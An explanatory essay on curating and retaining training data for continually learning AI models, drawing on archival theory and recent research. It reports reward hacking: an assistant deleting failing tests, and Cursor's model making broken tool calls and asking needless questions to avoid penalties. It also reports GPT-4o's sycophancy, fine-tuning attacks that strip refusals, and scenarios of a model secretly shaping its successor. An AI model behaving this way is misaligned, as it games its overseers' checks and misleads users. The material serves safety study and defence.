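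| Agent work logs: the steps an AI agent took on a task | Log is complete and includes failures; scoring rule has passed a review | Engineer from outside the team that wrote the scoring rule | 90 days | New tool or type of task; sudden rise in scores | Withdraw all logs scored under the faulty rule; correct the rule |
| Safety examples: model answers that teach the assistant what to refuse | Two people read every example | Head of safety | Life of the product, including old versions | Failed safety test; change of policy; six months since last review | Replace the example; test a trial checkpoint before release |

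In three of the four rows, nobody reads individual records before training. The approver signs off on a product version, a customer group or a scoring rule, and software admits every record that qualifies. Safety examples are the exception because people write or choose them, so there may be few enough to read in full. Removing them also takes more care, since deleting a bad example could leave the model with too little instruction on when to refuse.

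The ratings have two retention periods because they are of little use for training a day later, but an investigator may need them months later. Cursor tries to train each checkpoint on reactions to that same checkpoint, and Jackson and colleagues warn that older reactions make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far. Schellenberg similarly distinguished a record's value to the office that created it from its value to others.

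Conversations are bulky and private, so the company deletes most of them after 30 days. If someone discovers a fault after six weeks, investigators will have only the monthly sample. The sample's size follows Cook's limit for case files, so the sample would show roughly how common a given kind of exchange was, but it probably wouldn't contain the conversations that caused the fault.

Suppose that at noon on Tuesday the company adds a feature that lets the assistant work on a whole project alone. The assistant gets a high score if the project's tests pass at the end, and the outside engineer approves this scoring rule. At noon on Thursday, a customer complains that the assistant deleted the tests a program had failed instead of fixing the program. By then the model has been updated eight times.

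The curator stops updates and freezes the work logs, the ratings, the scoring rule, the eight new checkpoints and the last checkpoint from before the change. The register shows that only one new type of task entered training that week, so she searches only those logs. She finds hundreds of deleted tests, each in work that received a high score. She withdraws all the logs scored under that rule, and the company restores Tuesday's checkpoint, losing two days of useful learning from the other streams.

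Engineers then rewrite the rule so that deleting a test counts as a failure. If they only excluded logs with deleted tests, the model could learn to delete tests to avoid a penalty, just as Cursor's model learned to make broken tool calls. The company gathers fresh logs under the new rule, and the curator lifts the freeze once the investigation ends.

The schedule made the fault easier to trace but didn't prevent it. The engineer who reviewed the scoring rule missed the loophole. Wednesday's rise in scores would have led to a review only if someone had set the threshold low enough, and the company would have wanted scores to rise anyway. Monitoring similarly helped Cursor catch a fault. Its model had begun to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Staff noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

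### Where the analogy breaks

Archived records don't affect one another, so an archivist can appraise each series on its own. In training, the effect of one data stream depends on the others and on what the model has already learned. Ratings that favour short answers and work logs that reward finishing quickly might each be harmless alone, but together they could teach an assistant to skip its checks. If four people each approve one stream, nobody has approved the combination, so the illustrative schedule would need another line for the mixture, with its own approver. Archival schedules have no equivalent line to copy.

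When a model learns from its own use, selection also changes the data that arrives next, because each round of selection adjusts the weights that produce the next round of data. This data lacks the independence that Jenkinson valued in office records, which officials made with no thought of the archive. An archivist who rejects a series leaves a gap in the historical record, whereas rejecting failed examples at Cursor produced more failures of the same kind. Curators of training data therefore need to be able to admit something as an example of what not to do, a verdict that archivists never use.

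A second difference is that an archive preserves its records, whereas a model compresses its data into weights. Models sometimes reproduce passages from training, and Desai and colleagues cite research that extracted names and phone numbers from GPT-2. But nobody can rely on a model to return a particular document or to show where an answer came from. *Memory Without Origin*, an essay on requests to train AI on library and archive collections, warns that knowledge will circulate without traceable origins unless institutions set conditions on provenance before training starts.

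One federal rule on keeping records is a poor guide to archiving training data. It lets agencies destroy what the National Archives calls an intermediary record once they have used it to create a later one. A training batch resembles such a record, with the checkpoint as the later one, but the checkpoint can't replace the batch as evidence. A company that deleted each batch after training would have no way to find out what had gone wrong. Deleting a record also may not undo its effect on the model, because methods for removing its influence from the weights have serious limits. Even withdrawing a whole dataset may achieve little. Desai and colleagues report that developers had already trained many models on The Pile by the time it came off the web after a copyright complaint.

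For an archive, the hardest mistake to undo is destroying material. For a continually learning model, it is admitting the wrong batch, because undoing that may mean giving up everything the model has learned since. A company that wrongly refuses a batch can admit it later if it has kept a copy, although reactions to an old checkpoint will have lost some of their value. The strictest test should therefore come before a batch enters training, while the rules for storage can be more generous as far as privacy allows.

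Archivists judge what a record may be worth to future readers, while overseers judge what data will do to a model's behaviour, and the two judgements can conflict. A racist pamphlet may be indispensable to a historian but harmful for a chatbot to imitate. Archivists usually discard duplicates because they add no information, but in training, repetition strengthens an effect. Desai and colleagues note that models are more likely to reproduce passages that occur often in their data. A curator who applied Schellenberg's test of uniqueness would find the duplicates, but would then have to decide whether the repetition was useful for training.

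Schellenberg could find out whether historians would want the census forms only by waiting, but a company can train one checkpoint with a data stream and another without it, then compare them the same day. The comparison will show only the behaviours that someone has thought to test, and it measures the stream's effect only on the current model with the current data mixture.

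## Does choosing the data give control over the model?

Several research teams have trained models that differ only in a chosen part of their training data. Their results show that developers can use data to change what a model knows and how it behaves, sometimes substantially. There is less reason to think these changes last once the model starts learning again. Two companies that trained models on their users' reactions found that how they scored the data mattered as much as what it contained.

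### Leaving a subject out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can be kept from learning about a dangerous subject. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Developers usually train a finished model to withhold dangerous help, but an attacker can undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. The team reasoned that an attacker would find it harder to draw out information the model had never learned.

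The study concerned biology that could help someone make a weapon. To avoid handling real secrets, the team used a stand-in: harmless facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that experts had chosen as close to the threat. The team used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics, then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92 per cent of documents passed this search. For the rest, the team built a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to judge whether a document concerned the hazard or only shared its vocabulary. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

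The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set. The team preferred losing a good deal of harmless biology to letting hazardous text through. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, reusing some of the remaining text so that every model was trained on the same amount.

A model can beat chance on the standard test for this knowledge without having the knowledge, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right. The team therefore threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

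Next the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give them the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. The Wikipedia result may be the more useful one for a model that keeps learning, since most of what it learns will have nothing to do with weapons.

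The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone included it in the prompt. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the right abstract, and a web search could supply the same text. Circuit breaking did stop this, so each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

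People read very few of the documents in this experiment. They chose the subject, provided expert labels and decided to sacrifice harmless text, and software then sorted the documents. An archive's retention schedule similarly applies one person's judgement to records that person will never see.

The models were small by current standards, but there is some evidence that filters work better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as the unwanted subject. A filtered model with 1.8 billion weights would need about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well, and this multiple was lower for smaller models.

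Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, made a later and narrower cut to the training data of a much larger model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as an existing model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. As post-training grew, the model became steadily better at breaking into software, though nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the skill to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both, kept the general programming work, and planned to publish the weights.

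Moonshot also trained a version without removing the data, and tested both versions in-house on tasks based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version with the full data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The older K3 scored 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the data therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

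Moonshot's cut probably achieved so much less than the biology filter for two reasons. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered before the model had learned anything, whereas Moonshot began with a model that could already solve a third of the tasks. Second, hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a memory error understands much of what it needs to exploit one, but a model that knows general biology can't work out from it which mutations appeared in a particular experiment.

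But Moonshot's stated aim was modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent by Moonshot's count, so the cut took Kimi's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. The company could fairly say that it had not improved on the best freely available hacking tool, even though it was releasing a very capable one.

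### Text about how AI behaves

Training text may also affect how a model behaves. A lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on it may learn to predict that an AI assistant will act that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models the same size as O'Brien's. Each of their 4,174 test questions offers a good and a bad course of action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

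The team compared four training sets. The first was ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the documents. For the other two, they kept everything and added machine-written articles, stories and lectures, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems acting badly in one set and well in the other. They wrote these documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

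| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues note that many of their good documents show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. A model that has never read about such situations has no example to follow when it faces one. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues note that in other teams' work, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which few documents contain, but works poorly for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

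If so, a curator who wants to influence how a model behaves should spend less effort on rejecting text and more on finding or commissioning it. Samuels suggested that archivists could influence which records people create, and influencing which text people write may be the most effective thing a curator of training data can do.

The effect persisted after Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one given good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. The same stories raised the rate of bad choices before post-training and seem to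 have helped lower it afterwards, so a reviewer could not have judged their value by reading them.

Timing mattered too. In one model, the team added the good documents only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training. After post-training, that model made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on about ten times as many such documents spread over the whole of training. This helps a developer who wants to correct a model with few documents, but it is a concern in continual learning, where the latest text often comes from users.

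These were small models answering two-option questions, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning. Companies that have tried the idea on stronger models disagree about how much it achieves. Anthropic reports that its model Claude behaved better after training on stories of admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (a statement of the values it should have), and that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning and found that they could adopt different values, depending on which statement of intended behaviour their earlier training documents discussed.

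OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether such effects survive when a leading model is later trained to reason. According to a summary of the results by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the effects tend to disappear and bring no clear improvement on realistic tasks.

Baines and colleagues then tested where the method fails. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. The clerk can follow a charter that shares work out fairly or hire the cheapest crew. They first trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew, so the examples did not show which motive to prefer. When the team made the two conflict, the model followed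 the charter 90 per cent of the time.

They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the practice examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. By the team's counts, the replacements came to fewer than 100,000 tokens, less than 0.05 per cent of what the model had read about the charter. A curator who read 50 of the practice examples at random would have had a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none of the replacements.

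Talking to the model would not have exposed the change either. Both versions described the charter accurately and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect even without conflicting examples. Some models quoted phrases from the charter in their reasoning but still hired the cheaper crew.

The result comes from one fictional setting, and the team ran most versions of the experiment only once. A company also reinforces the values it wants at several stages of training, which may fix them more firmly than training on text about an imaginary charter would. But the result is a reason to doubt that the effects of careful curation before release will last if the model is later trained on even a small amount of contrary material.

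### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

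In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several weighted reward signals, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

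This can happen even when no rating is false. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.1 to 6.9. At 40 per cent the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to make flattery more common. The order switches when the ratings' share passes one third, even though the data stays the same.

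Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which looked good, and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

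The A/B results were also weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people use the product. A model that has just learned to earn thumbs-up will do well on these tests whether or not its answers have improved. The automated tests did not depend on users' approval, but they were not broad or deep enough to catch flattery. Only the testers' impressions gave any hint of the problem, and OpenAI's review process did not yet formally treat such concerns as grounds for blocking a release.

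OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which reduced the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company could recover quickly because it still had the old model and had released the update as a single step. Going back also meant giving up the update's other changes, including fresher data.

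It is hard to say which data a curator should have refused. The ratings came from real users who presumably meant them, so checking their provenance would have revealed no problem. Removing individual ratings would not have helped, because no single rating caused the problem. The decision that needed review was how much influence to give the ratings as a group. OpenAI says each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The illustrative schedule for a coding assistant leaves room for the same problem, because nobody approves the mixture.

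OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These measures all apply to the finished model, so they would catch a badly weighted signal by its effects, but somebody would still have to work out which signal was responsible.

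### Learning from programmers every five hours

Cursor trained more directly on users' reactions, and much more often. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the company already had simulated programming tasks for its Composer model, but found it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. It therefore trained on what programmers did with Composer's work, in cycles of about five hours. Each cycle needed a large batch, because a single reaction is weak evidence of whether the work was good.

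The method brought modest gains. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. A kept edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up, since the programmer has usually had some chance to find out whether it works.

The model also learned to exploit its scoring through the broken tool calls and needless clarifying questions described earlier. Both let it avoid a negative expected score on hard tasks. Cursor has not published its formula, but suppose that a good edit earns 1 point and a bad one loses 1. If the model has a probability *p* of getting a task right, its expected score for trying is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is negative whenever the model is more likely to fail than succeed. Cursor discarded examples with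 broken tool calls, which amounts to a score of zero, so on hard tasks breaking the call scored better than trying.

Once Cursor counted broken calls as failures, each one would score −1 in this example. An honest attempt has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, which is never less than −1, so it is always at least as good as a broken call.

The clarifying questions also let the model avoid a likely loss, but the same fix would have done harm here, because a question is often the right response to a vague request and Cursor wanted the model to keep asking in those cases. The problem was that the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, however rarely it edited anything. To correct the reward, staff had to decide how cautious a coding assistant should be, which they could not have learned directly from any programmer's reaction.

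Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is a bigger risk in live use but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real programmers have work to finish and complain when the model doesn't do what they need, so each exploit becomes a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, a higher score means a better model.

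The GPT-4o update is a good reason to be cautious about that argument, because ChatGPT's users were real people too, and those in the A/B test liked the model that flattered them. The difference may lie in how soon people discover a bad answer. A programmer whose code doesn't run usually knows within the hour, while someone who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant might not find out for a year. Users' reactions make a better reward when users soon discover bad answers through their own work, and a curator could check whether they do before admitting a stream.

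Cursor expects that as Composer takes on longer jobs, users will give feedback less often, but on a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. The company is also exploring versions of the model adapted to particular organisations or kinds of work. That could make the feedback more relevant, but it would also give curators many more feedback streams and checkpoints to track.

### When the missing material comes back

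O'Brien and colleagues treated fine-tuning on the missing subject as an attack. In a model that keeps learning, something similar can happen during normal use, which is one way that safety work stops being the last step. The easiest route is written memory. If a biologist pastes a paper into a conversation and the system saves a summary, the model will have that knowledge in later sessions. The knowledge is still missing from its weights, but the test with abstracts showed that this gives little protection once the text is in the model's context. The company can at least find the summary and delete it.

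The route through the weights is slower, but perhaps not very slow. For example, a research assistant might train on 5 billion tokens from its use in each five-hour cycle, with 1 per cent of them about the subject its developers filtered out. After six cycles, or thirty hours, it would have trained on about 300 million tokens about that subject, as many as in the whole of O'Brien's attack.

The comparison is rough, because a system like Cursor's learns from scores rather than simply imitating all the text it processes, and because a coding assistant would see far less biology than this. But O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be collecting good data, and note that the documents and test questions in their experiment had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. A company whose customers include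 biologists would receive such data for free.

A developer who filters the first training set also has to filter every later stream of data, including the notes in memory and any documents the model retrieves while it works. Filtering takes little enough compute to run on each batch. Cases where somebody has a good reason to use the removed knowledge are harder. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the knowledge out of the model and give trusted users access to a separate database on the subject. If the model kept learning, the company would also have to keep those users' conversations out of training, or the next checkpoint could make the restricted knowledge available to every user.

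A model's conduct seems to need stricter protection than its ignorance of hazardous facts. The filtered models resisted training on 300 million tokens about the subject they had missed, whereas fewer than 100,000 tokens reversed the preference for the charter. The experiments used different models and measured different things, so the ratio means little, but a gap this wide suggests that the two kinds of data need different entry tests. A filter for hazardous facts can probably miss an occasional document without serious harm. There is much less room for error in testing examples that teach a model how to act, and these include user reactions, which arrive in the greatest numbers.

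Good examples that a model trains on before release may not offset the bad ones that curators miss later. Training on narrowly unsafe material can make a model behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues tested whether training first on their documents about well-behaved AI would prevent this, and found that it did not.

The developer of an open-weight model such as Kimi loses control over what data the model is trained on once it publishes the weights. Anyone can download them and train the security material back in, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. A company that hosts its own model can continue to refuse data, but only if it filters each new batch and keeps updating the filter as people find new ways to describe the same things.

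## What must be kept, and can anything be taken out again?

A filter on incoming data controls what a model learns next, but it doesn't protect what the model has already learned. Training on a batch with nothing wrong in it can still weaken an old ability or rule of conduct. Curators therefore have to keep some data in use long after the model first learned from it. They also need a way to remove what the model learned from data they should have refused, because sooner or later they will admit some.

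### How new training erases old lessons

Nothing in the basic training procedure protects earlier abilities. The same weights serve many purposes, so changes that help with one subject can make the model worse at another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that was trained on maths problems and then on medical exam questions. Its accuracy on the maths fell by 32.5 percentage points.

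The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes stored older data into the new training data. If maths problems stay in the mixture, any change that makes the model worse at arithmetic raises its error on them, and training corrects it. Someone has to decide what goes into the store and how long it stays there.

Often that decision is automated. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a random 20 per cent of each new task's data to a store of fixed size, and discards the oldest examples when the store is full. If every batch is the same size and the store can hold one batch, an example lasts for five updates, or 25 hours at Cursor's pace. As a second safeguard, the system weakens the part of each update that overlaps with earlier ones. But discarding the oldest data first is a poor rule for safety examples, which developers usually introduce early and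 want to keep for the life of the product.

### Keeping a model's refusals

Safety training is easy to lose in this way. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data. They first trained a model on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then trained it on one of three ordinary tasks: solving maths problems, programming, or judging whether a film review was favourable. Afterwards they sent it harmful requests from three standard tests and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

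The model LLaMA2-7B gave harmful answers 66.0 per cent of the time after training on maths, 46.4 per cent after programming and 6.2 per cent after film reviews, although none of the training data in these three cases was harmful.

The team then adapted six methods from research on continual learning. The most reliable was a form of replay called dark experience replay. It stores harmful requests together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During later training, the quantity to minimise is

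error on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²,

where λ sets how strongly the old behaviour counts. This cut the attack success rate to 0.5 per cent after maths, 0.7 after film reviews and 0.5 after programming. The price was a small loss on the new task, with maths accuracy falling from 24.8 to 22.0 per cent.

A method that stores no examples, but keeps the most important weights close to their old values, still left the rate at 44.8 per cent after maths training. Another method, which compares the model's internal state with that of the safe model, did much better, at 2.7 per cent. Its rate stayed at that level when the team made a tenth of the maths data harmful, but jumped to 55.6 per cent when they made a fifth harmful. Replay stayed at 3.5 per cent, and reached only 4.8 per cent when three-tenths of the data was harmful.

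For maths, replay used only 250 stored safety examples. When a tenth of the new data was harmful, using 50 examples instead gave a rate of 3.5 per cent, up from 2.3. One person could read 250 examples in a day, so this is one of the few places in training a large model where reading individual records carefully could be worthwhile.

The content of the examples also matters. After training on the partly harmful maths data, the model with replay refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues suggest that the extra safety data makes a model oversensitive. They describe the store as harmful requests paired with refusals, so a curator might do better by also including some harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers.

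Bach and colleagues protect refusals without storing any safety data. Each training example has a gradient, which determines how training on it changes the model's weights, and some gradients are much larger than others. The team suspected that the examples with the largest gradients caused most of the damage to refusals. They trained models on different selections of 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1 per cent before training to 18.4 per cent with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent with a random selection and 5.8 per cent with gradients near the middle of the range.

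Their method therefore keeps only the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They tested it on three models, each trained on four tasks in a row: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the average attack success rate across the four stages.

| Model | All the data | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
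| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The random selections show that training on less data explains only part of the benefit. The method also reduced forgetting. Qwen3-4B's largest drop in accuracy at any one step was 5.6 points, down from 32.5. But the method needs 51 per cent more computation, and the results for LLaMA varied widely.

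The examples with large gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, where the safe model would have replied at length. A person reading them would have had no reason to object.

It's hard to say which approach is better. The two teams tested different models, their harmful requests only partly overlapped, and Bach and colleagues did not include replay in their comparison. Replay's test was harder in one respect, because some of the new data was harmful, and replay still held up. Selection by gradient suits someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model without its original safety examples. A developer who has those examples could use both methods. But neither team trained a model for more than four rounds, which a company that updates every five hours would complete in less than a day.

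Another option is to limit the weights instead of the data. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out that repeating every test after each update is often impractical. Their software calculates a region around the current weights where any model will still pass a chosen test, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If a later update would take the weights outside this region, the software moves them back inside.

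The guarantee holds whatever data produced the update. It also covers a long series of updates, so small losses can't build up past the limit. But it protects only what the test measures, and nobody has yet written a test that captures all of an assistant's good conduct. The experiments covered image recognition, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages.

### Keeping text that people wrote

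A model that learns from its own output can deteriorate in another way. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each generation predicted real text less well, and unusual material disappeared first. They called this effect model collapse.

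Sampling explains much of this. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease and a model writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the successor never learns about the disease and can't pass that knowledge on. Archivists who sample case files lose small groups for the same reason, but they draw the sample only once, while every generation of models samples the one before.

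Keeping original data limits the degradation. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the human text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), objected that developers don't normally throw away old data when they add new. They analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation adds the same amount of noise. The error after *n* generations is *n* times the first generation's error if new data replaces the old, but it never exceeds about 1.64 times that error if the data accumulates. Their experiments with small language models gave similar results.

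If all data is kept, each round of training is bigger than the last, which no company could sustain with several updates a day. Kazdan and colleagues, in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), tested a compromise in which real and generated data accumulate but each new model trains on a fixed-size sample of them. The models got worse slowly, without the runaway decline that comes from replacing all the old data each round. A company could improve on this by reserving a fixed share of each sample for human text.

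This risk varies by data stream. In the collapse experiments, models simply imitated earlier models. A programmer who deletes a bad edit adds information the model didn't have, so training on user reactions is less circular. The risk is greater when a company trains its model to imitate stored conversations or agent work logs, since the model wrote much of that text.

Curators who discard human text can't easily collect it again. Since chatbots became popular, new web pages have contained an unknown amount of machine-written text, and nobody can reliably separate it from human writing. A collection with known dates and authors is therefore worth keeping even if the current model has nothing more to learn from it. It would probably also pass Schellenberg's test of uniqueness.

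### Why deleting a file doesn't change the model

Suppose a model trains on batches A, B and C, and the company later deletes B. The weights stay the same, because training doesn't read the file again. Staff also can't simply reverse the change that B made, because the software calculated C's change from weights that B had already altered. Without B, C's change would have been different. Every later batch adds another change that depends on B.

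Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard for removal: training on the data and then removing it must produce each possible model with the same probability as never using the data at all. They note that nobody has an efficient way to measure how one example changed the weights, so the surest methods go back to a point before the model learned from that example.

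The simplest way to remove what a model learned from bad data is to restore an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this also discards everything else the model has learned since. Retraining from the beginning without the bad data keeps what the model learned from the good data, but takes an enormous amount of computation. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) cites about 1.7 million hours of processor time for training one model with 70 billion weights.

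Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for retraining with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). They divide the data into separate parts (shards), train a small model on each, and combine the models' answers by vote. To remove one example, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

With 20 shards, removing one example means retraining on a twentieth of the data. Several removals at once will usually affect several shards. For *S* shards and *K* randomly placed removals, the expected share of the data to retrain on is approximately

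1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*.

For 20 shards, this comes to 34 per cent after 8 removals, 60 per cent after 18 and 95 per cent after 60, so the benefit is almost gone after three removals per shard.

Slicing saves some more retraining time. The company feeds each shard's data to its model in stages and saves a checkpoint before each stage, so it can restart training from the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the bad example. On average this makes retraining at most one and a half times as fast, because later stages contain more data and take longer.

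Using 20 shards with 50 slices each, the team removed 8 examples from a model of shopping habits 4.63 times as fast as by full retraining, and 18 examples from a model that read house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each small model was trained on too little data. Starting from a model already trained on public images considerably reduced this kind of loss.

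These figures assume that the unwanted examples are scattered at random, as they might be when individuals ask a company to erase their data. A curator's mistakes are more likely to cluster in one stream or one week. If the company gave each stream its own shard, it could remove a whole stream by retraining a single model. The team suggests similarly grouping the data of people who are likely to request deletion.

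SISA is less suited to a chatbot. Small models can vote on whether a picture shows a cat, but it's not obvious how they should vote on a paragraph. When *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applied SISA to models that generate data, it had to replace the vote with combined samples from each small model. This works for a synthetic dataset but not for a reply to a question.

### Does the removed knowledge stay out?

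Approximate unlearning trains the finished model a little more to make the unwanted material less likely to appear. It takes much less computation than retraining, and its results on the usual tests are now close to those of retraining. Researchers often use the TOFU benchmark, which contains facts about invented authors that a model can learn only from the benchmark's data. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined measures of memory, privacy and general usefulness into a single score. The model tested had three billion weights, and its score rose from 0.08 to 0.73 after the paper's best version of unlearning removed a tenth of the invented authors. A model trained without those authors scored 0.74.

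A good score at that moment doesn't show that the knowledge has gone. Researchers can check by making a model unlearn a set of facts, retraining it on some of them, and testing it on the others. If the others come back, the model was still storing them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier tests of this kind in which more than 88 per cent of the knowledge returned after unlearning with leading methods. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless tasks can undo the removal.

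Newer removal methods work better, but not well enough to rely on. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 when removing 1 per cent of the TOFU data, against 0.83 for the next best, but both did worse after a single pass of training on the removed material. Models treated with several common methods quickly relearned what had been removed. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than those did, but not as well as retraining a model without the data. Choi and colleagues also report that less knowledge is recovered with their method.

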